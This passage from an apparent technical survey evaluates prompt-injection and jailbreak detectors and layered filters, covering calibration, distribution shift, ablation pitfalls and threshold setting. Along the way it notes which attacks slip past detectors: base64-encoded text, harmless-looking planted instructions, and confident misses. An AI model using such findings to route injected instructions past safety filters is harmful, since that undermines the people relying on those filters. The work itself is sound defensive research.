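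A related method, batch calibration, averages the model's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled texts and treats that average as a bias to remove. If every text in the batch is harmful, the average should be high, and the method wrongly corrects it. Batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE on a set of 100 harmful prompts from 7.6% to 24.9%. On ordinary traffic, where nearly every text is harmless, the average should be low, and the method would wrongly correct that too.

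### Better probabilities, the same missed attacks

In October 2026, Lan and colleagues published a larger test, this time on prompt injection. They compared both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, Jev and an LLM judge on 47,611 inputs. They fitted the temperatures for Prompt Guard 2 on 2,000 other examples and the judge's on 1,000. They did not adjust Jev's probabilities, because its developer, TypeSafe, says it trained the model to give calibrated ones.

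| Detector | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Attacks missed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 | 64.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, raw | 0.821 | 0.817 | 5.064 | 93.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, scaled | 0.571 | 0.439 | 1.104 | 93.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, raw | 0.801 | 0.794 | 4.625 | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, scaled | 0.607 | 0.495 | 1.259 | 90.8% |
| LLM judge, raw | 0.221 | 0.163 | 0.664 | 17.1% |
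| LLM judge, scaled | 0.269 | 0.165 | 0.550 | 17.1% |

Temperature scaling made the larger Prompt Guard 2 model less confident that the attacks it missed were benign. Their average score rose from 0.011 to 0.287, but none crossed 0.5, because temperature scaling never moves a score past that point.

The scaled probabilities were also poor in absolute terms. Their log loss of 1.10 was worse than the 0.69 that a filter would get by giving every input a score of 0.5. Raising the temperature far enough brings the log loss close to 0.69, so the fitted temperature must have been too low for the test inputs, even though it came from a separate sample chosen for this purpose.

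Attacks made up 88.2% of the test set, so a filter that gave every input a score of 0.882 would have had a Brier score of 0.104 and a log loss of 0.363, both better than those of any detector in the table. Platt scaling could have reached those figures on data with the same mix, because with a slope of zero it gives every input the same score. But an offset that suits a mix of 88% attacks would make almost every message in ordinary traffic look suspicious.

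The test set has a high share of attacks, and it also draws most of its attacks and most of its harmless texts from one source each. BIPIA supplied 86% of the attacks, and PIDS-Bench supplied 97% of the harmless texts. The pooled results therefore mostly describe how each detector scores BIPIA's instructions hidden in documents against PIDS-Bench's harmless prompts. A detector that did badly on BIPIA would do badly overall, even if it did well on other attacks.

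The comparison between Jev and Prompt Guard 2 isn't quite even, because only Prompt Guard 2 had calibration data. Lan and colleagues didn't test Jev with its own temperature. Jev's training does not seem to have removed the need to check its probabilities on local data.

### When a low calibration error hides missed attacks

Pooled calibration error can also be low when a detector misses nearly every attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested Protect AI's classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on several kinds of attack. One test set had 778 harmless documents and 60 containing scams or misinformation as planted instructions. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had an ECE of 0.062 on this set, which many teams would accept, but its average score for the 60 attacks was 0.093.

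Attacks made up 60 of the 838 documents, or 7.2%, so a filter that scored every document zero would have an ECE of 0.072. The model's ECE was only slightly lower. With 100,000 harmless documents and the same 60 attacks, the same filter would have an ECE of 0.0006. Biswas proves more generally that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the ECE.

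Biswas's remedy is to calculate the calibration error on attacks alone, which gives 0.907 here. This figure equals one minus the average score of the attacks, so it doesn't measure calibration. A filter that gave all 838 documents a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated but would get 0.928, slightly worse than Prompt Guard 2. The 0.907 is useful as evidence of poor detection, so it belongs next to recall in a report, but it can't replace ECE.

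Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack. He set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a standard data set and kept it for all the other tests. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. Their average confidence that a missed attack was harmless stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure.

Part of that consistency follows automatically from the low threshold. The threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model was 0.004, so any attack it missed scored below that and counted as at least 99.6% harmless. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average. Lan and colleagues provide stronger support because their threshold was 0.5. A missed attack could have scored anything up to 0.5, but the same model's missed attacks averaged 0.011.

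### A Platt curve on unfamiliar text

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, fitted a Platt curve on one kind of text and applied it unchanged to nine others. Their detector uses a tree-based classifier to compute a score for harmful intent from the attention weights inside Llama 3.1 8B, which show how strongly the model connects different parts of a prompt. This detector isn't a released guard model, so the results are indirect evidence about products such as Prompt Guard 2. The design is unusually clear, though, because only the text changes between tests.

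| Text | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the calibration texts | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| English after a round trip through translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.138 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.123 |
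| Text in base64, an encoding | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.283 |

The correction worked almost perfectly on familiar text. It also helped on most of the unfamiliar texts, but the remaining errors were 7 to 31 times as large as on familiar text. It made calibration worse on the English round trip, where the raw scores were already fairly well calibrated and the curve made them underconfident. The detector's ranking was excellent on this text, so an engineer who measured only AUROC on new data wouldn't have learned that the old curve no longer fitted.

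On base64 text, the ECE fell by more than half, although the detector couldn't distinguish harmful from harmless text before or after the correction.

### Three causes of failure

Calibration can fail on new data because the base rate or the scale of the scores has changed, or because the detector no longer ranks attacks above harmless texts. The simple model behind Platt scaling shows how these causes differ. Suppose again that raw scores for each class are normally distributed with variance 8, centred on 2 for attacks and −2 for harmless texts, and that half the texts are attacks. A text with score s is then an attack with probability σ(0.5s).

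| What changes | Correct probability afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | σ(0.5s) | 0.84 |
| Attacks fall from 50% to 1% of inputs | σ(0.5s − 4.6) | 0.84 |
| Every score halves | σ(s) | 0.84 |
| Every score falls by 2 | σ(0.5s + 1) | 0.84 |
| Attacks now score like harmless texts | 0.5 for every text | 0.50 |

**A changed base rate** requires only a new offset. Luo and colleagues isolated this effect by giving harmful and harmless prompts equal total weight in every data set. The ECE of the raw scores on WildJailbreak then fell from 0.366 to 0.149, about as low as with the Platt curve, so more than half of the original error came from the mix of prompts. An operator can correct for this with the base-rate formula, but needs a reasonable estimate of the new rate.

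A change in score scale can affect the slope, the offset or both. After equalising the shares of harmful and harmless prompts, Luo and colleagues found that the best threshold from familiar text also worked well on WildJailbreak for their main score, with an F1 of 0.790 against a possible 0.796. For another internal score, the old threshold gave an F1 of 0.420, while the best threshold would have given 0.725. That score still ranked the prompts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.784, but its values were no longer comparable with those on familiar text.

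Thresholds set on harmless text alone have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues chose a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts and caught 3% of harmful ones. A threshold reset on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would have caught 25% of the harmful ones.

Refitting the temperature can correct a change in how logits spread around zero, but a shift in one direction requires Platt scaling. Both methods need labelled texts of the new kind.

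Neither method can fix **lost ranking**. Biswas tested Protect AI's classifier on documents with planted instructions that change an LLM's behaviour but contain nothing harmful in themselves. Its AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. When he reset the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks. Refitting a Platt curve on such data would give a slope near zero and return roughly the base rate for every document. Those probabilities would be calibrated, but an operator couldn't use them to decide which documents to block.

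It can be hard to tell whether a model's scores have only shifted in scale or no longer rank attacks above harmless inputs. Biswas also used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge. On the same kind of planted instruction it missed 80.5% of attacks, but its AUROC was 0.909, and he concludes that only the threshold was wrong. He is probably right in part, since the judge flagged just 0.1% of harmless documents when the threshold was meant to allow 1%. But he reset the threshold only for the three classifiers, not for the judge. Lan and colleagues' judge had a similar AUROC but caught few attacks at a 1% FPR, so resetting the threshold may not help at the low FPRs an operator needs.

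An engineer with labelled examples from the new traffic can check for the causes in turn:

| Check | If the check fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter catch enough attacks at an acceptable FPR, using the best threshold for the new data? | Lost ranking | Retrain or replace the detector |
| With the old mix of attacks and harmless texts restored by weighting, are the old probabilities still right? | Changed score scale | Refit the temperature or Platt curve |
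| Is the share of attacks the same as before? | Changed base rate | Add an offset |

If attackers move from typed prompts to web pages, the base rate, the scores and the ranking will probably all change at once. The ranking should be checked first, because recalibrating a filter that can't separate attacks from harmless texts wastes effort and may produce a misleadingly low ECE.

### Scores with nothing in the middle

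Calibration can do little for some detectors because nearly all their scores are extreme. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, studied a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The probability of its verdict was zero or one in 99.8% of cases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about 10% of its recall, because there were almost no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold.

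Na's measurements suggest that scoring a text by the share of "harmful" verdicts across several runs of the reasoning would add little. Repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text, so nearly every text would still get a score of zero or one. Each run also took about ten seconds.

Na trained an alternative called ResponseGuard, which gives a score directly in about 68 milliseconds. Its ECE was 4.3%, and scaling with a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. ResponseGuard mainly screens LLM outputs, sometimes with an image, so its figures may not apply to prompt injection. The comparison still shows that a team planning to use thresholds or a review band should look at a histogram of a model's scores before choosing that model.

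### What training can change

Scaling applies one curve to all scores, so it can't repair inconsistent treatment of similar texts. Pinneri and Louizos give an example of two polite refusals with safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Temperature scaling can't move them to the same side of 0.5. Platt scaling can, but it also shifts the scores of every other text. Giving the two refusals similar scores requires training the model to treat them alike.

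Training also determines which event a score predicts. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and sent them to Llama 3.1 8B. According to an automated judge, 27 of them produced harmful answers. The researchers' score for harmful intent distinguished the harmful requests well from harmless ones in the same templates (AUROC 0.803), but it tended to rank the 27 successful attacks below the 73 failures (AUROC 0.220).

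This affects decisions based on expected damage. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed and only 14.8% of those that succeeded. A calibrated probability of harmful intent measures how likely a message is to be an attack, but the expected damage also depends on whether the attack would work. The usual calculation assumes that missed attacks do the same average damage whatever their score, which was not true in this experiment.

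No positive slope could have corrected the ranking, and a negative slope would have reversed it but also ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the same internal measurements, using the outcomes as labels, its AUROC for success was 0.930. The measurements therefore contained information about success, but the original labels didn't record outcomes.

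The finding is based on only 27 successes and may be specific to scores of this type. Llama Guard's verdicts on the same prompts were unrelated to success, with an AUROC of 0.507. Biswas's classifiers did not show the reversal either.

Training for calibration is less certain to help. Jev's ranking was clearly better than that of a scaled Prompt Guard 2 model, but its probabilities were not. Biswas recommends training that penalises confident misses and teaches a model to recognise planted instructions even when their content is harmless, but he didn't test either proposal.

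### Does referring uncertain cases help?

A review band relies on a detector's mistakes lying mostly in the middle of its score range, as ResponseGuard's did. Its error rate was 17.2% overall, but 5.5% on the cases that remained after the least confident half were referred for review. Per 1,000 cases, that is about 28 mistakes among the 500 it decided and about 144 among the 500 referred, compared with 86 if the referred cases had been chosen at random.

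Lan and colleagues found the opposite for prompt injection. Their filters classified inputs with confident scores on their own and sent the rest to the LLM judge, starting with the inputs whose scores were closest to 0.5. The researchers then measured how many inputs each filter had to send to the judge for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks.

| First-stage filter | Inputs referred | System FPR | Average delay |
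|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 91.9% | 40.6% | 3.7 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 92.5% | 43.7% | 3.7 s |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% | 3.9 s |

Temperature scaling did not change the Prompt Guard 2 results because it preserves the ranking of scores by their distance from 0.5, so the filter refers the same inputs first.

Even with a better reviewer, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model would have had to send most inputs to review. It scored 39,119 of the 41,981 attacks below 0.5, and a system that misses 1% can let through only 419. If the model decides the unreviewed cases at a threshold of 0.5, at least 38,700 attacks have to go to review, which is 81% of all test inputs. The equivalent minimum for Jev is 56%, so its much higher actual review rate also reflects the order in which it referred cases.

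The reviewer added to the false alarms. Lan and colleagues chose its threshold, 0.053, to avoid missing attacks. On its 1,000 calibration examples, it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples, so sending it a harmless message is nearly the same as blocking the message. A more discriminating reviewer should raise fewer false alarms, though it might miss some attacks.

These figures are a limited guide to deployment because attacks made up such a high share of the inputs. Under the researchers' example penalties, in which a false alarm counts as 1, the system with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model averaged a penalty of 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have averaged 0.12, because so few inputs were harmless. On ordinary traffic, the share of messages referred would depend mainly on how many harmless ones score near the middle. The 92% therefore does not predict a reviewer's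 workload, though the confident misses behind it are a real weakness of the detectors.

Biswas predicted that a filter which refers only uncertain cases will pass its confident misses without review. He ran no experiment on referral, but Lan and colleagues' results support his prediction for Prompt Guard 2. ResponseGuard probably did better partly because its test resembled its training data more closely. Shire and Kim's classifiers also produced confident false alarms, scoring many hard-benign inputs above 0.9.

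Before paying for reviewers, an operator can plot the scores of known mistakes. If most fall within the review band, referral will catch them. If they cluster near zero and one, the filter should also refer messages on some other basis, such as a signature match or an untrusted source. Reviewing a small random sample of allowed messages would also find some of the harmful messages that the classifier confidently scored as safe, which no rule based on the classifier's own confidence can do.

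## Audits and ablations of complete layered filters

A classifier's test scores don't measure how much it contributes to a complete filter, because other stages determine which messages reach it and whether its output affects the final result. A team at Iskenderun Technical University in Türkiye has done two detailed studies of this contribution in its own filters, CASCADE and BARBICAN. Both filters screen text for systems that use the Model Context Protocol.

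### One run, two sets of scores

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE on 5,000 records, of which 3,479 were attacks and 1,521 were harmless. They ran it in three configurations:

- The rule engine alone has 93 regular expressions. It applies NFKD, replaces look-alike letters, decodes formats such as Base64, and checks four versions of each text. It blocks whatever it flags.
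- The pipeline combines rules with an embedding stage, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares it with 561 distinct reference texts. A policy stage then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.
- The third configuration adds a local Llama 3 model, which reviews some of the referred texts.

| Configuration | Recall and FPR, counting referrals as flags | Recall and FPR, counting only blocks | Share referred |
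|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 61.05%, 6.05% | 61.05%, 6.05% | 0% |
| Pipeline | 94.77%, 11.70% | 0.80%, 1.51% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline with LLM review | 94.77%, 11.70% | 42.28%, 4.73% | 38.6% |

Without LLM review, the pipeline blocked only 51 records and referred 3,424. An operator with nobody to read the referrals must either let them through, admitting 99% of the attacks, or block them, stopping 11.7% of the harmless texts.

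The 68.5% referral rate is high partly because 70% of the records were attacks. The pipeline referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless records, or about 10%. If it referred ordinary messages at the same rate, a service with 100,000 messages a day would need people to read about 10,000 of them.

### Fixed wrappers gave away the answer

About two-thirds of the records (3,281) consist of one of five fixed introductions followed by another text, which nearly always also appears on its own elsewhere in the corpus. Four of the introductions contain suspicious phrases and appear only before attacks, while the fifth is neutral and appears only before harmless texts. A rule that checked only for the four attack introductions would catch 72.84% of all attacks with no false alarms, which is better than the 93 regular expressions did.

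Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure the wrappers' effect directly because the corpus contains the same texts with and without them. The wrappers made the pipeline's decisions more accurate for both harmless texts and attacks. It flagged 21.15% of harmless texts on their own but only 3.21% of their wrapped copies, while the rate for attacks rose from 86.00% to 97.99% with wrappers.

On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline had 85.84% recall at a 21.13% FPR. These figures are a better guide to performance on new messages than the headline scores, but they may still be too favourable because the team developed the filter and its thresholds on the same corpus, which also contains 412 of the embedding stage's 561 reference texts. The pipeline flagged 92.41% of the unwrapped attacks that were also reference texts, compared with 83.18% of the others.

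The labels contain some errors too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen false alarms that the pipeline had raised and the rule engine had not. One was a real attack with the wrong label, and another was a question about repairing a cracked pipe.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the embedding stage

The rise in recall from 61% to 95% can't be attributed to the embedding stage alone, because the pipeline also adds the policy stage and uses a different rule module from the rule engine that the team tested alone. By itself, that module would have had 83.53% recall and a 52.66% FPR. The researchers discovered this undocumented difference by comparing the two rule components' outputs record by record.

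Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş conclude that the later stages mainly remove false alarms raised by an overactive rule module, since the FPR falls from 52.66% to 11.70%. However, the wrappers account for most of that fall. The module flagged all 747 wrapped harmless texts but only 54 of the 774 unwrapped ones. The published counts, restricted to unwrapped records, lead to a different conclusion:

| Component | Recall on 945 unwrapped attacks | FPR on 774 unwrapped harmless texts |
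|---|---|---|
| Rule engine tested alone | 44.0% | 6.3% |
| Pipeline's rule module | 45.4% | 7.0% |
| Whole pipeline | 86.1% | 19.9% |

On these records, the two sets of rules perform almost equally well. The later stages nearly double recall but almost triple the false alarms. Here, those stages mainly serve as an extra detector and hardly check the rules' decisions.

The embedding stage probably accounts for many of the extra detections, but these counts can't separate its effect from that of the policy stage, which has its own override rules. To isolate the embedding stage's effect, the team would have to rerun the pipeline with only the embedding score replaced by a constant.

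### Decisions that depended on the order of the inputs

According to its documentation, CASCADE blocks a text when its combined score reaches 0.49. In the pipeline without LLM review, this rule blocked 24 attacks among the first 48 records and nothing in the remaining 4,952.

The cause was a warm-up period. A calibration component supplies the thresholds for each request, and it uses different ones until it has processed a minimum number of requests, 50 by default. The corpus contains 1,120 groups of identical texts, and the pipeline made inconsistent decisions within 13 of them. In 12 of these groups, it blocked an attack early in the run and referred a copy later. In the other, it allowed a harmless text and later referred a copy.

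The warm-up barely affected the scores that count referrals as flags, because only one record changed from allowed to flagged. It could mislead a developer much more, because someone who starts the filter, tries twenty messages and sees it block the attacks has tested only the warm-up behaviour. Sending the same messages again after a few hundred others would show the difference.

The other 27 blocks came from a guard meant to find leaked passwords and keys in responses from outside tools. The test included no such responses, so the pipeline gave the guard the first 100 characters of each input instead. The guard blocked texts containing words such as "password", including a question about how to reset a forgotten one. Of the texts it blocked, 23 were harmless, and these were the pipeline's only false blocks, so the 1.51% FPR doesn't measure the embedding stage or the rules.

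The released code contains four candidates for the review threshold, from 0.36 to 0.49. It caps some scores at 0.05 below the threshold and raises others to 0.02 below it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 158 recorded scores at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34, which identified the threshold as 0.36. They couldn't recover the block threshold used after the warm-up, because the pipeline hadn't logged its combined score or the thresholds for each request.

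### The delay and cost of LLM review

The audit also measured the delay of each configuration, in milliseconds, in single runs on a MacBook Pro:

| Configuration | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.63 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Pipeline | 11.6 | 12.0 | 32.2 |
| Pipeline with LLM review, all records | 34.4 | 834 | 3,266 |
| Pipeline with LLM review, records sent to the LLM | 2,231 | 2,513 | 4,315 |

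The median delay of 34.4 milliseconds does not reflect the time the LLM takes, because only 32.56% of the records reached it. Most of those records were attacks. About 7% of the harmless records reached the LLM, so on similar traffic the mean delay would be closer to 200 milliseconds than to 834.

The LLM blocked 1,492 referred texts, of which 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless. It recommended allowing another 93, but the policy stage still left them all for a person to review, so the only harmless texts the LLM removed from the human queue were the 49 it wrongly blocked.

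The LLM stage saves money only when attacks make up more than about 7% of traffic. This estimate assumes that the LLM handles live messages as it handled these records and costs nothing to run, that a human review costs half as much as a false block, and that human reviewers never make mistakes.

Letting the LLM clear texts without human review would not necessarily help either. Of the 90 texts it judged not to be malicious, 57 were harmless and 33 were attacks. Where a missed attack does serious harm, sparing the harmless texts a review would not justify letting the attacks through.

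### Three meanings of "off"

CASCADE's results show that an ablation can easily change more than one component. Even removing a single component can give a misleading result, as it did with BARBICAN, the same team's other filter.

BARBICAN combines regular expressions, embedding scores, a memory of known attacks and several handwritten rules. When a prompt's score falls between two thresholds, a small neural classifier called the arbitrator gives a verdict. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports that the complete filter had 80.67% recall and a 4.16% false positive rate on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks.

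With the arbitrator switched off, the filter must still do something with the 7,453 prompts that the arbitrator would have received, and there are at least three possibilities:

| Treatment of the prompts when the arbitrator is off | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Continue as allowed prompts, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Remain unresolved, and block unless a release rule applies | 135 |
| Use the filter's own fallback, which treats them as attacks | 12 |

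The arbitrator appears 56 times as important under the first definition as under the third. Under the first, recall falls five points to 75.29%. Most of that drop comes from changing the prompts' status from unresolved to allowed, which has little to do with the arbitrator's judgement, although the whole drop would count as the arbitrator's contribution in a conventional ablation.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then left the arbitrator on and replaced its answers with a constant. Always answering "attack" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while always answering "harmless" changed 140 other decisions, all for the worse. The arbitrator's answers could therefore affect 152 decisions, all on attack prompts, so the best possible arbitrator for this test was one that always answered "attack".

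### Why a perfect classifier couldn't help

When a prompt goes to the arbitrator, BARBICAN lets it through only if the arbitrator classifies it as harmless and a separate release rule accepts it. The arbitrator's classification therefore matters only for prompts that the release rule would accept.

Suppose that 100 prompts reach the arbitrator, of which 95 are attacks and five are harmless, and that the release rule would accept only four, all of them attacks:

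| Arbitrator's answers | Attacks released | Harmless prompts released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "attack" | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Always "harmless" | 4 | 0 | 91 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The perfect classifier labels all five harmless prompts correctly, but the filter still blocks them. The filter does no better than a classifier that labels every prompt an attack.

Suppose the release rule would accept ten prompts, of which seven are attacks and three are harmless. A classifier that always answers "attack" still gives 95 correct decisions, and one that always answers "harmless" gives 91. A perfect classifier gives 98, because it releases only the three harmless prompts.

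Let H and M be the numbers of harmless prompts and attacks, respectively, that the release rule would accept. Relative to blocking everything sent to the arbitrator, each harmless prompt released adds one correct decision and each attack released removes one. A classifier can therefore gain at most H correct decisions over always answering "attack" and, by the same reasoning, at most M over always answering "harmless". Its gain over the better of these two constant answers is at most the smaller of H and M.

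In BARBICAN, H was 0 and M was 152. The bound assumes that the release rule uses only the arbitrator's label, that the arbitrator doesn't influence decisions on other prompts, and that earlier decisions don't affect later ones. BARBICAN has one rule that depends on a user's past behaviour, but it never fired in the normal run. The bound weights all errors equally, but because H was 0, no other weighting would make a real classifier better than the constant.

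An engineer can find H and M with only two runs, one with the normal filter and one with the stage always answering "harmless". The prompts that reach the stage and pass the filter in the second run are the ones the stage's answers can affect.

### Better classifiers in the same position

The bound predicts that improving BARBICAN's arbitrator can't improve its decisions on this corpus. The team first tested this by correcting a tokenizer setting that had been inserting "unknown" tokens between words. The arbitrator's AUROC rose from 0.392, worse than chance, to 0.855, but the filter's recall fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The corrected arbitrator classified more prompts as harmless, and because 96.8% of the prompts it received were attacks, most of those classifications were wrong. The release rule let 53 attacks through instead of 12.

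They then replaced the arbitrator with Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model. On the prompts it received, this model had an AUROC of 0.916 and correctly classified 202 as harmless. The filter still blocked all 202, and the swap changed only 16 decisions across the whole corpus.

The same model had much more influence when it replaced the embedding stage, whose score helps determine which prompts go to the arbitrator. It changed 1,015 decisions, raising recall to 81.31% and lowering the FPR to 3.69%. But using it in both places reduced recall to 75.94%. The filter's rules for combining the two stages no longer fit, so the model's scores in the earlier stage caused the filter to accept many more "harmless" verdicts in the later one.

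A more basic doubt about BARBICAN comes from a separate test set of records from the original public collections that are not in the corpus. The complete filter caught only 31.2% of 900 attacks and flagged 18.0% of 1,103 harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2, a single small model, did better on both measures by itself, catching 78.2% of the attacks and flagging 16.9% of the harmless texts at a threshold the team had chosen on its own synthetic prompts.

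BARBICAN probably scores much better on the main corpus because of how the team built that corpus. The team's own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and the filter includes five handwritten rules for patterns that this generator produces. Disabling those rules reduced recall on the corpus from 80.67% to 73.18%, a larger drop than switching off the arbitrator caused under any definition.

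### A team auditing its own filters

Because the researchers had built both filters, they could log every stage, add switches to the code and repair components, whereas an outsider testing a commercial filter usually sees only its final decisions. The researchers also published results that reflect badly on their own work. The first version of the CASCADE paper, posted in April 2026, presented the rule engine's results as those of the complete system, and later versions corrected this.

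But the same two people built the filters, chose the tests and interpreted the results. Another team's filter may have none of these faults, or different ones. The mathematical bound applies to any filter that meets its assumptions, but the audits can't show how many filters are as restrictive as BARBICAN.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested a simulated filter built from public models rather than their own code, in which Prompt Guard 2 sorted the inputs and Llama Guard 3-1B decided the uncertain cases. Those cases were more evenly mixed, with 47.75% attacks, and the release rule would have accepted 1,231 harmless prompts. On the main corpus, Llama Guard made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant. Switching it off and fixing its answers had effects of similar size, so ordinary ablation isn't always misleading. On the separate test set, however, Llama Guard's AUROC on the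 uncertain cases was 0.560, barely better than chance.

They also examined SafeHarness, an agent defence from another group. It sends a text to an LLM only after a regular expression has matched, and flags the text if either the expression or the LLM does. The match alone is enough to flag the text, so the LLM can't change the outcome. The LLM may still help, because it rewrites the text before the agent receives it.

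An audit sampled 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating stages to measure their contribution. None of the evaluations reported what share of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks, although how much a stage can contribute depends heavily on that share.

### Checking other published ablations

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three layers. Layer 1 checks the user's message with signatures and a classifier. Layer 2 labels each part of the prompt with its source and scans retrieved documents. Layer 3 checks the LLM's answer, so only part of the system is an input filter. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal, averaged over three LLMs.

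| Layers in use | Successful attacks | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The abstract mentions an evaluation on 5,080 samples, but the test set has only 508, made up of 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. A rate of 11.3% is about 32 of the 284 attacks, and a sample this small gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 15%.

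The test attacks may also overlap with the training data. GPT-4o created 1,440 of the data set's attacks by rewording others, usually twice each, and Ahmed and colleagues describe no step that kept the rewordings together when they divided the data. With 80% of the samples in the training set and a random split, a test attack with two close variants would have at least one of them in training 96% of the time. The sources they describe add up to 2,240 attacks, but their data set table lists 2,840.

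The full system's false positive rate (FPR) of 4.8% is hard to accept. Layers 2 and 3 alone have an FPR of 7.4%, and adding a layer that can only block more inputs can't lower that rate if the questions and settings are the same. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Layer 2 removes attacks before they reach Layer 3, but that can't reduce false alarms on harmless questions.

They also claim that the layers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1. The results do support a weaker claim, that the layers together stop more attacks than they would if they worked independently. If each layer stopped the same proportion of attacks regardless of the others, 17.3% would succeed with all three in use, compared with the reported 11.3%. This is plausible because Layer 1 checks only the user's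 message, while Layer 2 also scans documents.

The delay measurements are more straightforward. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the median delay was 2.1 milliseconds for signature matching, 18.4 for the Layer 1 classifier, 11.5 for Layer 2 and 29.2 for Layer 3. The total was 61.2 milliseconds, excluding the LLM. As in CASCADE, the regular expressions account for very little of the delay.

Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz, in *Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, combine quick rules, a semantic classifier and checks on the LLM's behaviour. They report a precision of 1.000, a recall of 0.950 and an accuracy of 0.974, but the abstract doesn't give the number of test prompts. The scores imply that roughly half were attacks. For example, a filter tested on 60 attacks and 56 harmless prompts would get exactly these scores if it missed three attacks and raised no false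 alarms. With only 56 harmless prompts, the true false positive rate could be about 5%, so the perfect precision means little without the sample size. The reported scores are also for the combined model, so they don't show what each layer contributes.

Alzahrani's PromptGuard, a different system from Meta's Prompt Guard, has an ablation that tests its layers individually and together. According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, the evaluation doesn't report how inputs pass between layers, what share of the inputs reaching later layers are attacks, or what happens to a layer's inputs when it is off. BARBICAN's results show that such choices can change a layer's apparent contribution by a large factor, so PromptGuard's layer scores are hard to interpret.

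PromptScreen normalises text and uses a support vector machine based on word frequencies as one stage of its filter. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach in GuardChain, which runs regular expressions, then a lightweight classifier on a CPU, then a neural model on a GPU. When training and test prompts came from the same nine sources, the lightweight classifier decided 80% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Majhi and colleagues checked that no test prompt was an exact copy of a training prompt, but this check wouldn't detect a copy with one word changed.

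They also trained on four sources and tested on five others. The lightweight classifier confidently labelled 72% of the new attacks as harmless, so the neural model never received them. Sending 20% of the inputs to the neural model raised the pipeline's F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573. Attacks made up 97% of this test set, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have had an F1 of about 0.98.

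## Setting thresholds on real user traffic

An operator can directly control how many ordinary users a filter blocks by setting the threshold from the scores of harmless messages in the filter's own traffic. The operator can't learn that number from a test set made mostly of attacks.

### A threshold from harmless scores

With an FPR budget of 1% and a sample of 10,000 harmless messages, the quantile threshold is the hundredth-highest score. The filter should then flag about 1% of similar messages in future.

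Setting the threshold at a quantile of harmless inputs' scores works even if the scores are uncalibrated, because it uses only their order. It doesn't need the accurate probabilities and base rate required to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. The quantile is computed without any attacks, so the engineer has to measure recall separately.

Tied scores can make a target false-positive rate impossible to achieve. If 3% of harmless messages get the maximum score of 1.00, the filter can flag all of that 3% or none of it, so it cannot flag just 1% of harmless messages.

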